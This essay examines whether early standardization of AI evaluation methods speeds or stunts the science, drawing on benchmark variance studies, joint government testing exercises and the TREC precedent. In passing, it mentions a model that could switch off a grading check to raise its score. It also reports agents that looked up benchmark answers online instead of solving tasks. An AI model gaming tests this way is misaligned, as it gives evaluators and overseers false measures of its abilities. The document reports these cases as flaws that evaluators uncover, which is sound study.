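# Does Early Standardization Speed or Stunt the Science of AI Evaluation?

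## What an AI evaluation is and which parts of it a standard can fix

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave, together with the procedure for running and scoring that test. Developers run evaluations to compare models and to decide whether one is safe to release. Governments run them to judge risks, such as whether a system could help with cyberattacks, and companies use the results when choosing what to buy. The methods are young. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Researchers still disagree about what many of the tests measure, yet governments, standards bodies and laboratories are already writing common methods for them. Whether that work speeds up the science or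 locks in poor practice depends a good deal on which parts of an evaluation the standards fix, since a standard can settle some parts and leave the rest open.

NIST is the US government's measurement agency. Its AI centre has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's news pages, and by November 2026 NIST's page for it was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that page, the centre works on voluntary guidelines and tests commercial models by agreement with their developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, joins the institutes of nine countries and the European Union. The International Organization for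 Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards through committees of national bodies. Their joint AI committee is preparing a document on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed. More than 35 national bodies attended the April 2026 meeting that considered it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and ISO lists it as still under development.

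### The repair test: one evaluation from start to finish

An invented example shows the choices involved in building an evaluation. A public institute wants to know whether a new language model could do the work of programmers who repair security flaws in software, so it builds an evaluation called the repair test.

The staff start by naming their construct, which is the ability or tendency they want to measure, as distinct from the resulting score. They choose "the ability to repair security flaws in unfamiliar code". For the tasks, they collect 200 short programs, each with one known flaw. Their scoring rule counts a repair if the flaw is gone and the program still does its job. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems, is a benchmark. This benchmark is already narrower than the construct, because working programmers deal with very large programs and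 often haven't been told that a flaw exists.

The next part is the test set-up, which is everything besides the tasks that affects a score: the wording of the prompt, the software that sends it, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the grader. In the repair test, the model gets a short instruction, a tool for running code, no internet access and one attempt per program. Before the scored run, the staff try out different prompts to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They must not do this on the programs they will score, because they would be tuning the prompt to those programs. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside organizations that test models, suggests a rule of thumb for dividing the tasks. The institute follows it by looking closely at 4 programs, tuning the prompt on 146 and keeping 50 unseen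 for the final score.

Results also vary with how an evaluation is run. According to NAAIMES, a model's answers can differ between runs even with its randomness setting at zero, and two companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B has been reported to score both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, because the evaluations used different software.

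A script then grades each repair by running hidden checks on the program. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the criterion, the quality that makes an answer good, from the metric, the function that turns that quality into a number. Testers who confuse the two cannot ask whether the metric was a sensible choice. In the repair test, the criterion is a program that is safe and still works, and the metric is the share of programs that pass the checks. A model that switches off a check raises the metric without repairing the program.

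The model passes on 20 of the 50 programs, so the institute reports 40 percent. If the 50 programs are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 50, or about 0.07. The 95 percent margin is then roughly 14 percentage points either way, so a rival model that scores 48 percent may be no better. Changing the number of attempts can move the score by more than this margin. If the staff had allowed three tries per program and counted any success, a model with a 40 percent chance on every program at every try would score 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, while a model that always repairs the same 20 programs and never the other 30 would still score 40 percent. A single-attempt score of 40 percent is consistent with either model, or with anything in between.

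Last, the institute draws a conclusion. An accurate log is enough to support the conclusion that "the model repaired 20 of these 50 programs." To conclude that "the model could take over repair work from programmers," the institute needs evidence of construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct, and external validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the test.

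### Kinds of standard, and when one becomes compulsory

English uses "standard" for two things that French names separately. One is the *étalon*, or measurement standard. In its vocabulary entry *measurement standard*, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines this as a realization of the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and uncertainty, used as a reference. One of its examples is a 1 kg mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms. Laboratories calibrate their scales against such masses. The repair test has no equivalent. Nobody has defined a unit of repairing ability, so the test's 200 programs cannot realize one, though they are a little like a reference in that anybody could measure a model against them.

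A *norme* is a documentary standard, a written set of rules or guidelines. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) uses the ISO/IEC definition: "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", for common and repeated use. Much of the existing text on AI evaluation is guidance that might one day form the basis of such a document. De facto standards are methods that nearly everyone uses although no body has adopted them. *A Guide to Documentary Standards* (DeVaux, 2001) gives Microsoft's Windows as an example and adds that formal adoption sometimes follows, as it did for the programming language C. In AI testing, the closest candidates are shared programs for running benchmarks. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) names two of them, the LM Evaluation Harness and HELM, as existing standards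 for giving tests, but finds no widely adopted framework for developing and validating tests.

Most documentary standards are voluntary, so a laboratory that dislikes the repair test's prompt can use another and explain why. Once a regulation or purchasing contract refers to the standard, however, it becomes in effect mandatory for that purpose, as DeVaux explains. Revision also becomes slower. A regulation that cites the standard only by name and number may not need to change when the standard does, but one that copies the text has to be amended too. DeVaux reports that US agencies were already struggling to keep such references up to date.

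Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not name a protocol. Until a European harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and those who follow neither must demonstrate some other adequate means. The law therefore requires developers to use standardized methods before there is agreement on which methods those are. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) asks what the state of the art in model evaluation is, and gives biosecurity as an area where there is no consensus on any evaluation.

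### Six parts that a standard can fix separately

Documentary standards can cover very different things. NIST's *Documentary standards* mentions definitions of terms, procedures, test methods and sampling, among others. It helps to divide an AI evaluation into six parts, any of which an agreement could fix without fixing the others.

| Part | What an agreement could fix in the repair test |
|---|---|
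| Vocabulary | "Attempt" means one complete submission of a repaired program |
| Reporting | Every published score comes with the model version, the number of attempts and the margin of error |
| Data formats and software | The layout of the log files, and the program that sends the tasks and records the answers |
| Procedure | The prompt, the tools, the single attempt and the grading script |
| Test items | The 200 programs |
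| Pass mark | At 60 percent or more, a developer must add safeguards before release |

Vocabulary is probably the easiest part to agree on. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks given to a model, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. A shared definition would let readers compare documents without guessing which sense applies. But a definition can cause problems if it assumes a theory that may be wrong. Suppose a glossary defines "cyber capability" as finding and repairing flaws, and later work shows that models can be good at one and bad at the other. The editors can quickly change the entry, but every report that relied on the old one will still treat the two abilities as one.

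Reporting rules would fill a large gap. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting that a reader would need to reproduce the result. With agreed rules, a sceptic could rerun the repair test, or at least see that one laboratory's 40 percent came from a single attempt and another's from three. Such rules hinder later change very little, since evaluators can report fully on any method, even a new one. Still, a list of required settings will omit those that nobody has thought of yet, and filling in forms takes work. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, and they chose a permissive standard that remains useful when people leave fields blank. That makes adoption easier,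 but a standard that allows blanks will not by itself get the missing settings reported.

Shared data formats save researchers from having to convert results from one format to another. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 formats among results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They built a common format, with converters, so that others can analyse results from many sources without paying to run the models again. A format can become outdated if, for example, it stores only a question, an answer and a score, and researchers start testing models that edit files and run code for an hour. Batzner and colleagues therefore number the versions of their format, so that new ones can add fields for new kinds of test without anyone rewriting the old records, though information those records never captured will still be missing. Shared software is harder to change than a shared format because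 the scores depend on it. If forty laboratories run the repair test with the same program, and that program cuts off long answers, all forty will report the same wrong score and take their agreement as confirmation.

A common procedure makes two scores comparable by prescribing the details of testing, so that a difference between the scores reflects the models and not how people tested them. DeVaux distinguishes performance standards, which state what a product must achieve, from design standards, which state how to make it. Performance standards generally leave more room for innovation, but DeVaux argues that design standards are often right for test methods, because the need for comparability can outweigh everything else. For AI, however, NAAIMES holds that testers should always grade answers in the same way, but that how strictly they should fix the prompts and settings depends on the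 question the evaluation is meant to answer, since a prompt that suits one model badly shows little about what that model can do. Suppose a better prompt for the repair test raises the score from 40 to 55 percent. The institute can adopt it and lose the comparison with last year's models, or keep the old prompt and go on publishing a score it knows is too low.

A standard can go further and fix the test items. If every laboratory scores its models on the same 50 programs, no laboratory can look better because it happened to draw easier ones. But developers may train on those programs, on purpose or by accident, and once the best models all score near the top, the test no longer separates them. If the programs are then replaced, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless testers can run some models on both sets and use the results to convert the old scores, a method known as score linking.

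A pass mark turns a measurement into a decision. Setting one is a separate step from developing the test method. In the NIST equipment standards that DeVaux describes, which cover items such as bullet-resistant vests, the agency's staff develop test methods and also set minimum performance requirements. A laboratory can fire at a vest in the agreed way before anyone has settled how much protection is enough. Agreeing on a pass mark lets developers know in advance what will happen at 60 percent, but it makes nearly everything else in the test harder to change. The model in the repair test is well below the mark with one attempt and could be above it with three, so any improvement to the procedure also changes what it takes to pass. People who gain or lose by that change will then argue over what would have been a technical correction.

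### The case for fixing methods early and the case against

Early standardization means fixing a common method before there is good evidence that the method measures its construct. Even a ten-year-old benchmark could be an early standard if nobody had ever checked what it measures. Of the six parts of an evaluation, the definition best fits the procedure, the items and the pass mark. A file format measures nothing, so the only worry about standardizing it early is that it may be clumsy.

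Supporters of early standards can argue that waiting is circular. Finding out whether the repair test measures repairing ability takes comparable results from many models and laboratories, and the results won't be comparable until the laboratories test in the same way. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that agreed practice "should enhance comparability between evaluations and so strengthen the science". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) makes a fuller argument about a neighbouring field, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. It answers the objection that it is too early for standards by proposing drafts instead of a finished framework. It concedes that early attempts will be imperfect, but argues that they bring disagreements into the open and that a field that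 waits may grow too large and varied to organize afterwards.

There is some precedent for a standard that starts loose and becomes stricter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers its own list as a starting point and suggests that institutions could later require selected items. It cites the TOP Guidelines on research transparency, which a committee proposed in 2015 and which were substantially updated in 2025, after a decade of use by thousands of journals and organizations. This history is encouraging for disclosure rules but gives weaker support for standardizing a test, because a journal can tighten its disclosure rules without making its earlier articles incomparable with its later ones.

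The opposing argument begins from the same need for evidence. NIST warned in 2024 that a standard which gets ahead of the underlying science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The deeper fear is that such a standard also keeps people from discovering its flaws. Once the repair test is the common method, developers train their models to do well on it, and regulators and buyers ask for its score. A researcher who builds a better test, one that uses large programs and gives no hint that a flaw exists, has no earlier results to compare with and finds few laboratories willing to pay for a second run. The result is lock-in, where people keep using a method they know to be inferior because switching is costly or only works if others switch too. A milder objection is that techniques change so fast that a standard for any one of them will soon be useless, which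 would waste the standard-writers' time but would not mislead anybody.

The two sides disagree about whether a common method tends to expose its own faults or hide them. Both can be right about a single evaluation. Suppose five laboratories agree only on how to log and report the repair test. Their pooled logs might show that a third of the "repairs" had deleted the feature containing the flaw, which would be evidence that the test fails to measure its construct. No laboratory would have trusted that evidence from its own handful of cases. Suppose instead that the laboratories agree on the 200 programs and the 60 percent mark. Developers then have a reason to get good at short programs with a single flaw, and anyone who proposes different programs is proposing to reopen a regulatory threshold, which makes it harder to act on the faults that shared logging would reveal sooner.

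NIST made a similar distinction in its 2024 plan. It classed terminology, test methods and metrics as urgently needed and ready for standardization, though it noted that some sub-topics needed more study. It also said that testing and evaluation datasets needed more scientific work first, which fits the argument above. Its view that test methods were ready is harder to accept, because a year and a half later NIST still described consistent practices as barely emergent. The two claims conflict most directly over procedure, because a fixed prompt and a fixed number of attempts make scores comparable but are also what a better understanding of the models is most likely to overturn.

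## What common methods add: reproducibility, comparability and shared tools

The case for common methods rests on the fact that a model's benchmark score depends on the test set-up as well as on the model. When laboratories choose their set-ups separately, their scores can vary by more than the real differences between models. Testing every model in the same way removes that variation. Any remaining disagreement is then likely to be a traceable error, and laboratories can build on each other's results instead of repeating the work.

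Much of this holds up, with reservations. The choice of set-up affects results enormously in some kinds of test but hardly at all in others. A common set-up removes less of the variation than expected, because it can suit some models better than others. Errors come to light only when laboratories share detailed records, and sometimes only because one laboratory used a different method.

### How much scores vary with the test set-up

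The conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, almost 15 percentage points apart, date from 2023. Some of the largest recent gaps come from tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls when it stops. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently of developers, reports how scaffolds affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

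*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more such cases. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 55.4 percent with another. Six leading models using the first scaffold were within 4.9 points of each other, so the scaffold mattered about twice as much as the choice among those models. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68 to 34 percent when testers replaced a scaffold built for software work with a general-purpose one. These gaps are probably larger than usual, because Zhang and colleagues were looking for striking examples and a specialized tool ought to beat a general one.

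On multiple-choice tests, changing the set-up can move a model's score a lot but may have less effect on which model comes first. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 questions under 26 set-ups. These differed in the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the software read the model's written answer or took the option the model rated most probable. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31 to 89 percent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so a careful tester who saw a strong model score 31 percent would suspect the set-up. Four different models came first under at least one set-up, but two of them won 24 of the 26, with median leads of about 180 and 100 questions. The other two won one set-up each, by one question and by three.

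Epoch AI compared its own scores for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with the published scores, nearly all of them from the developers, and found close agreement. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rewording the prompts also had a small effect. It moved a typical model's overall score by 0.034, while 0.242 separated the best model from the worst. Some models moved as many as seven places in the ranking, but mostly in the middle, where the scores were close together.

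Other parts of the set-up can matter too. Testers often use a second language model as the grader, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under five wordings of the grader's instructions. On a reading test, models changed places in 43.3 percent of the comparisons between wordings, but on a dialogue test they never did. Scores for the same model can also differ widely depending on which company hosts it. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's tests of GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond gave around 80 percent through some hosts and below 40 percent through others. Part of that gap came from servers that returned error messages or empty replies, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment.

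The Every Eval Ever project, which collects results in a shared format, gives a broader view of the problem than individual cases, which cannot show how common it is. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests and results, and compared the old and new scores item by item. Most of the scores matched, and the team could explain many of those that did not. On one benchmark, the software followed the same instructions but picked different examples because the order of the data had changed. On another, the official records for one model held only empty answers, all marked zero, while the rerun produced real answers and slightly higher scores.

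Batzner and colleagues also found results that differ only because programs calculate the same measure differently. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. For Llama-2-7B, one program gives a perplexity of 5.47 and another gives 8.79, because one averages the model's errors over tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and the other over whole words. Comparing the two numbers would wrongly suggest a difference in quality.

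Reuel and colleagues compared results that several organizations had reported for the same model and benchmark. In 51.9 percent of these cases, the scores differed by more than the team's 5 percent threshold. But only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, so for most published scores nobody knows whether another laboratory would get the same number.

### Why testing on more items doesn't help

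Suppose two laboratories each test a different model on 500 items. One model gets 74 percent right and the other 66 percent, a gap of 8 points. With scores near 70 percent, the standard error of each is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 2.05 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 2.9 points. It would be somewhat smaller if both models answered the same items and tended to miss the same ones. The gap is 2.8 times this error. Two equally good models would show a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the first model looks clearly better.

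Now suppose that each laboratory's set-up also raises or lowers its score by an unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error on the difference becomes the square root of 2.9² + 5² + 5², or about 7.6 points. Two equally good models would now show a gap of 8 points or more about three times in ten. The laboratories might respond by using more items, but this barely helps:

| Items per model | Error on the difference if set-ups have no effect | Error if each set-up adds a standard deviation of 5 points |
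|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.9 points | 7.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.1 points |

Adding items to a test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the effect of a laboratory's set-up, which applies to every item. Laboratories with different set-ups could therefore spend four times as much on testing and still be unable to tell which model is better.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that scores vary by 5 points between set-ups. If they varied by only 1 point, as they might on a test like GPQA Diamond, the error with 500 items would be about 3.2 points, and standardizing the set-up would help very little. For agents, 5 points looks reasonable or even low.

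A common method cannot remove the noise between runs of the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A model's score with the same scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging several runs gives a steadier score than any single run. But a laboratory that averages 20 runs under an unusual set-up gets a precise measurement of the model's performance under that set-up only.

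### What a common set-up removes and what it leaves

The strongest practical argument for a common procedure is that it can reduce error without extra testing. If both laboratories use the same set-up and it shifts every model's score by the same amount, the shifts cancel, and the error in the example falls from 7.6 points back to 2.9.

But set-ups don't shift every model equally. In an example Zhang and colleagues give from SWE-bench Pro, adding one search tool to an otherwise identical scaffold reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose half of the variance from set-ups affects all models alike and the other half is particular to each model. A common set-up then cancels only the shared half, and the error on the difference between two models' scores is the square root of 2.9² + 12.5 + 12.5, or about 5.8 points. The laboratories would also stop noticing the problem, because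 the same set-up would favour the same model each time they repeated the test. The result would be reproducible, but the models' scores still wouldn't be comparable.

One remedy is to test every model under several set-ups. With five set-ups chosen at random, the model-specific part of the error shrinks, and the total error falls to about 3.7 points. Zhang and colleagues accept either one fixed scaffold for all models or a grid of models and scaffolds, provided the testers disclose what they used. They do not want the whole field to adopt a single scaffold, which would build one team's design choices into every result and leave out any gains from better scaffolds. But the grid is expensive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, mostly with one or two scaffolds per benchmark.

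Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out how much the best systems can do. A government institute that wants to know whether a model could help an attacker needs the second kind of test, because a low score from an unsuitable fixed set-up could give false reassurance.

### What government institutes learned by testing together

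The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint exercises, chiefly to study testing methods. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first. In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. They met weekly, recorded their settings and used two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot.

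On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American, British and Singaporean teams all gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than 5 points. They exchanged code and logs and found that the gap arose because their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

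The teams also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, but this time they deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. The standard deviation of these three scores is about 4.7 points, close to the figure in the worked example above. The scores differed because the teams had made different efforts at elicitation, not because of a bug. To use a common method, they would have had to agree on how much effort was right.

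Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes this exercise. The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports on its two parts.

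In the part that Singapore led, participants tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two language models graded the agents' behaviour, and people who spoke each language checked the grades. They disagreed with one grader in about 23 percent of cases and with the other in about 28 percent. The automatic graders were too lenient in most languages. If every institute had used the same automatic grader, their grades would have matched each other far more often than they matched human judgments.

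For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran two models on the same two benchmarks, with ten attempts per task and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each team then varied some settings. Doubling the token limit hardly changed the results. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, made one model less accurate and barely affected the other, so a single standard temperature would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Participants who read the transcripts found that the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The scores may therefore have understated what these models could do, although a better agent could have worked around the faults. UK AISI notes that the exercise covered few models and few variations, so its advice on particular settings may not carry over to newer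 systems.

### Shared software and item-level results

With Inspect, one of the platforms in the 2024 exercise, laboratories can share tools without standardizing the whole test. UK AISI released it in 2024 as free software for building and running evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has three main components: a dataset of items, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. A laboratory can replace the solver, for instance to try a better prompt, and keep everything else. Inspect can run the same test on models from different companies, and it logs each run.

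Epoch AI runs its evaluations on Inspect. It lightly modified existing Inspect versions of GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, and wrote its own versions of others, such as FrontierMath. It also publishes its task definitions so that others can see nearly the exact code. Shared software does not make results comparable by itself, because two laboratories that use Inspect can still choose different prompts and get different scores. But it makes those differences easier to find. It also makes new tests easier to build, which helps prevent lock-in.

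Shared tools can save a lot of time. Kapoor and colleagues built a shared program for testing agents that cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by running many tasks in parallel. Connecting a new benchmark had previously taken as much as a week of one person's work. They also filled gaps in earlier results. Before their work, only two of their nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold, so researchers could compare few of those models fairly. Reusing old results also saves money. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, rerunning the tests in the Every Eval Ever collection would cost up to $370,000, even without agents or repeated runs.

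How much others can reuse depends on what a laboratory publishes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that laboratories should publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its mark, as well as the average score. Suppose one item in a test of 500 has the wrong answer in its key. The error changes a model's score by at most 0.2 percentage points, so nobody will notice it from average scores. With item-level results from 100 models, the faulty item stands out, because strong models tend to be marked wrong on it while weaker ones are more likely to give the answer in the key.

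To show that such releases are practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. With as few as 11 models, a researcher could easily mistake a chance pattern in the responses for evidence that an item is faulty.

Item-level data also let readers check a researcher's conclusions. Parupudi published a record of whether each model got each question right under each of the 26 set-ups. Parupudi concludes that models next to each other in the ranking are tied on the questions that both answer consistently, and that their order comes almost entirely from questions whose result changes with the set-up. But both models answer very few questions consistently. For four of the eleven pairs, they did so on only 75 to 158 of the 3,679 questions. These questions are probably very easy or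 very hard for both models, so a tie on them is unsurprising. Readers can test this explanation on the published data.

Publishing test items lets developers train on them. The item-level paper describes this risk as manageable, but some items are dangerous in themselves. UK AISI reports a proposal from the Canadian AI Safety Institute that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets, such as those on cyberattacks or on chemical and biological weapons. That seems sensible, but outsiders would then have the least chance to find errors in some of the tests that matter most for public safety.

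### Did shared evaluation speed up search research?

Search technology is an older case of shared evaluation. Around 1990, researchers had no good way to compare their document search programs, and the largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents. In 1992 NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which supplied about 750,000 documents, a set of queries, and judgments of which documents were relevant to each query. Research teams ran their programs on the same material and met every year to discuss what had worked and failed.

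*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimated that every dollar spent on TREC brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The lower figure covers only the organizations that answered the survey, and the higher figure extends the estimate to the whole United States. Respondents also credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009.

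These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The research institute RTI, which did the study under contract to NIST, asked researchers whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to their work, then raised or lowered the amount until the answer changed. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the starting amount can influence answers in this kind of survey. They found respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a society for search researchers, and 91 of the 93 Americans who replied had used TREC's collections. People who had found TREC useless, or had left the field because of it, were unlikely to have taken part. The estimate also assumes that without TREC nothing similar would have existed up to 2009, although Rowe and colleagues grant that another government agency might eventually have set one up.

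Test results give firmer evidence of progress. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, who tested successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had improved significantly by 1997, and the researchers' own system had improved by 20 to 25 percent a year on average. Without TREC, nobody would have had such a clear measure. But the analysis has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to TREC. Computers were also getting faster, and the web was creating demand for better search.

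Hal Varian, later Google's chief economist, gives a plausible account of how TREC could have helped. In the mid-1990s, Eric Brewer was looking for search techniques, and Varian helped him find the right people. Brewer learned of a formula that another Berkeley researcher had published at TREC and used it as the basis of the Inktomi search engine. The story suggests that TREC's yearly meetings and published papers mattered as well as its common test. Because TREC provided data, money, meetings and a method all at once, the study cannot separate their effects. A better study might compare branches of search research that got their own TREC competition early with similar branches that got one later.

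Even if TREC did speed up the field, it is weak evidence for *early* standardization. Its method grew out of work that Cyril Cleverdon began at Cranfield in England in the 1950s, so by 1992 researchers had had decades to examine it. TREC's main novelties were the size of its collection and the number of people using it. Varian also told the researchers that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. AI tests could fall behind in the same way, and most have a much shorter history than Cranfield's method had.

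### Can a common method make everyone wrong in the same way?

The GSM8K exercise partly supports the fear that shared software hides mistakes. The three institutes found the fault only because their programs differed. If they had all used Singapore's first version, they would all have reported a score near 90 percent.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark partly because many of its tasks were broken and could reject a correct solution. A laboratory that followed the procedure perfectly would have reproduced those errors. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which the post also criticizes.

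Supporters of common methods can reply that shared records help researchers find errors that laboratories have in common. The best evidence comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who published the logs of all their agent runs and used a language model to search those of four benchmarks for odd behaviour. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. One scaffold for a customer-service test had leaked test data to the agent, and the team discarded its results. Another benchmark included an instruction not to guess, and some models withheld correct answers because they weren't certain. Any laboratory using the same scaffold or prompt would have had the same problem, and the scores alone would not have revealed it.

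When laboratories share a test, one correction can also benefit all of them. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's experiments running Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent benchmark used by many laboratories, with six different allowances of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous allowances. Moderate increases mainly prevented crashes, while larger ones let agents solve problems they otherwise couldn't. The team behind Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the time, processing power and memory for each task in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

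Reading logs works best for finding errors that look strange. It is less useful when the fault lies in a rule that everyone takes for granted, and comparing results with a competing test may then be the only way to notice it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, that set similar tasks. On rating the severity of software flaws, their rankings of the same ten models had a correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The benchmarks used different rules for extracting and scoring answers, which may explain the disagreement. If the field had adopted only one of them, researchers would have had a single ranking and no sign of a problem.

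The cybersecurity part of the 2025 joint exercise suggests a way to get most of the benefit of common methods with less of the risk. Every team first ran the same baseline, which made their results comparable, and then changed something to see whether the result held. This would expose a badly chosen temperature or time limit, but not a scoring rule that rejects good solutions, because every variation would use the same rule. To find that kind of error, someone has to check whether the rejected solutions show the ability the test is meant to measure.

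## Whether the tests measure what they claim to measure

Laboratories that test in the same way can agree on a score and still misinterpret it. For example, developers have supported claims like "reasons at graduate level in science" with scores on GPQA, the larger benchmark from which the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond come. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent right, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with full access to the web. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent. A model that scores 80 percent does better than those specialists on these questions, but showing that it reasons at graduate level requires other kinds of evidence.

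### Four kinds of evidence for one claim

The first issue is coverage, meaning how well the questions represent everything the claim is about. Graduate students in science design experiments, notice when an instrument is faulty and make sense of papers that contradict each other. A question with four options tests little of this. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) uses GPQA as its main example. It notes that experts wrote the questions but warns that they may leave out relevant topics, and it suggests mapping them against the subfields of each science. The Diamond subset is narrower still, because it keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. That rule removes bad questions, but it also removes questions on which competent scientists disagree, which are the subject of a lot of research.

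Another kind of evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If several tests measure scientific reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests with similar aims mostly agreed when they measured abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Safety tests often didn't, and for some pairs that supposedly measured the same tendency, the correlation was zero or negative. The paper does not conclude that these safety tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies. But a regulator who made one of them the standard test of bias would be choosing one of those tendencies, perhaps without realizing it.

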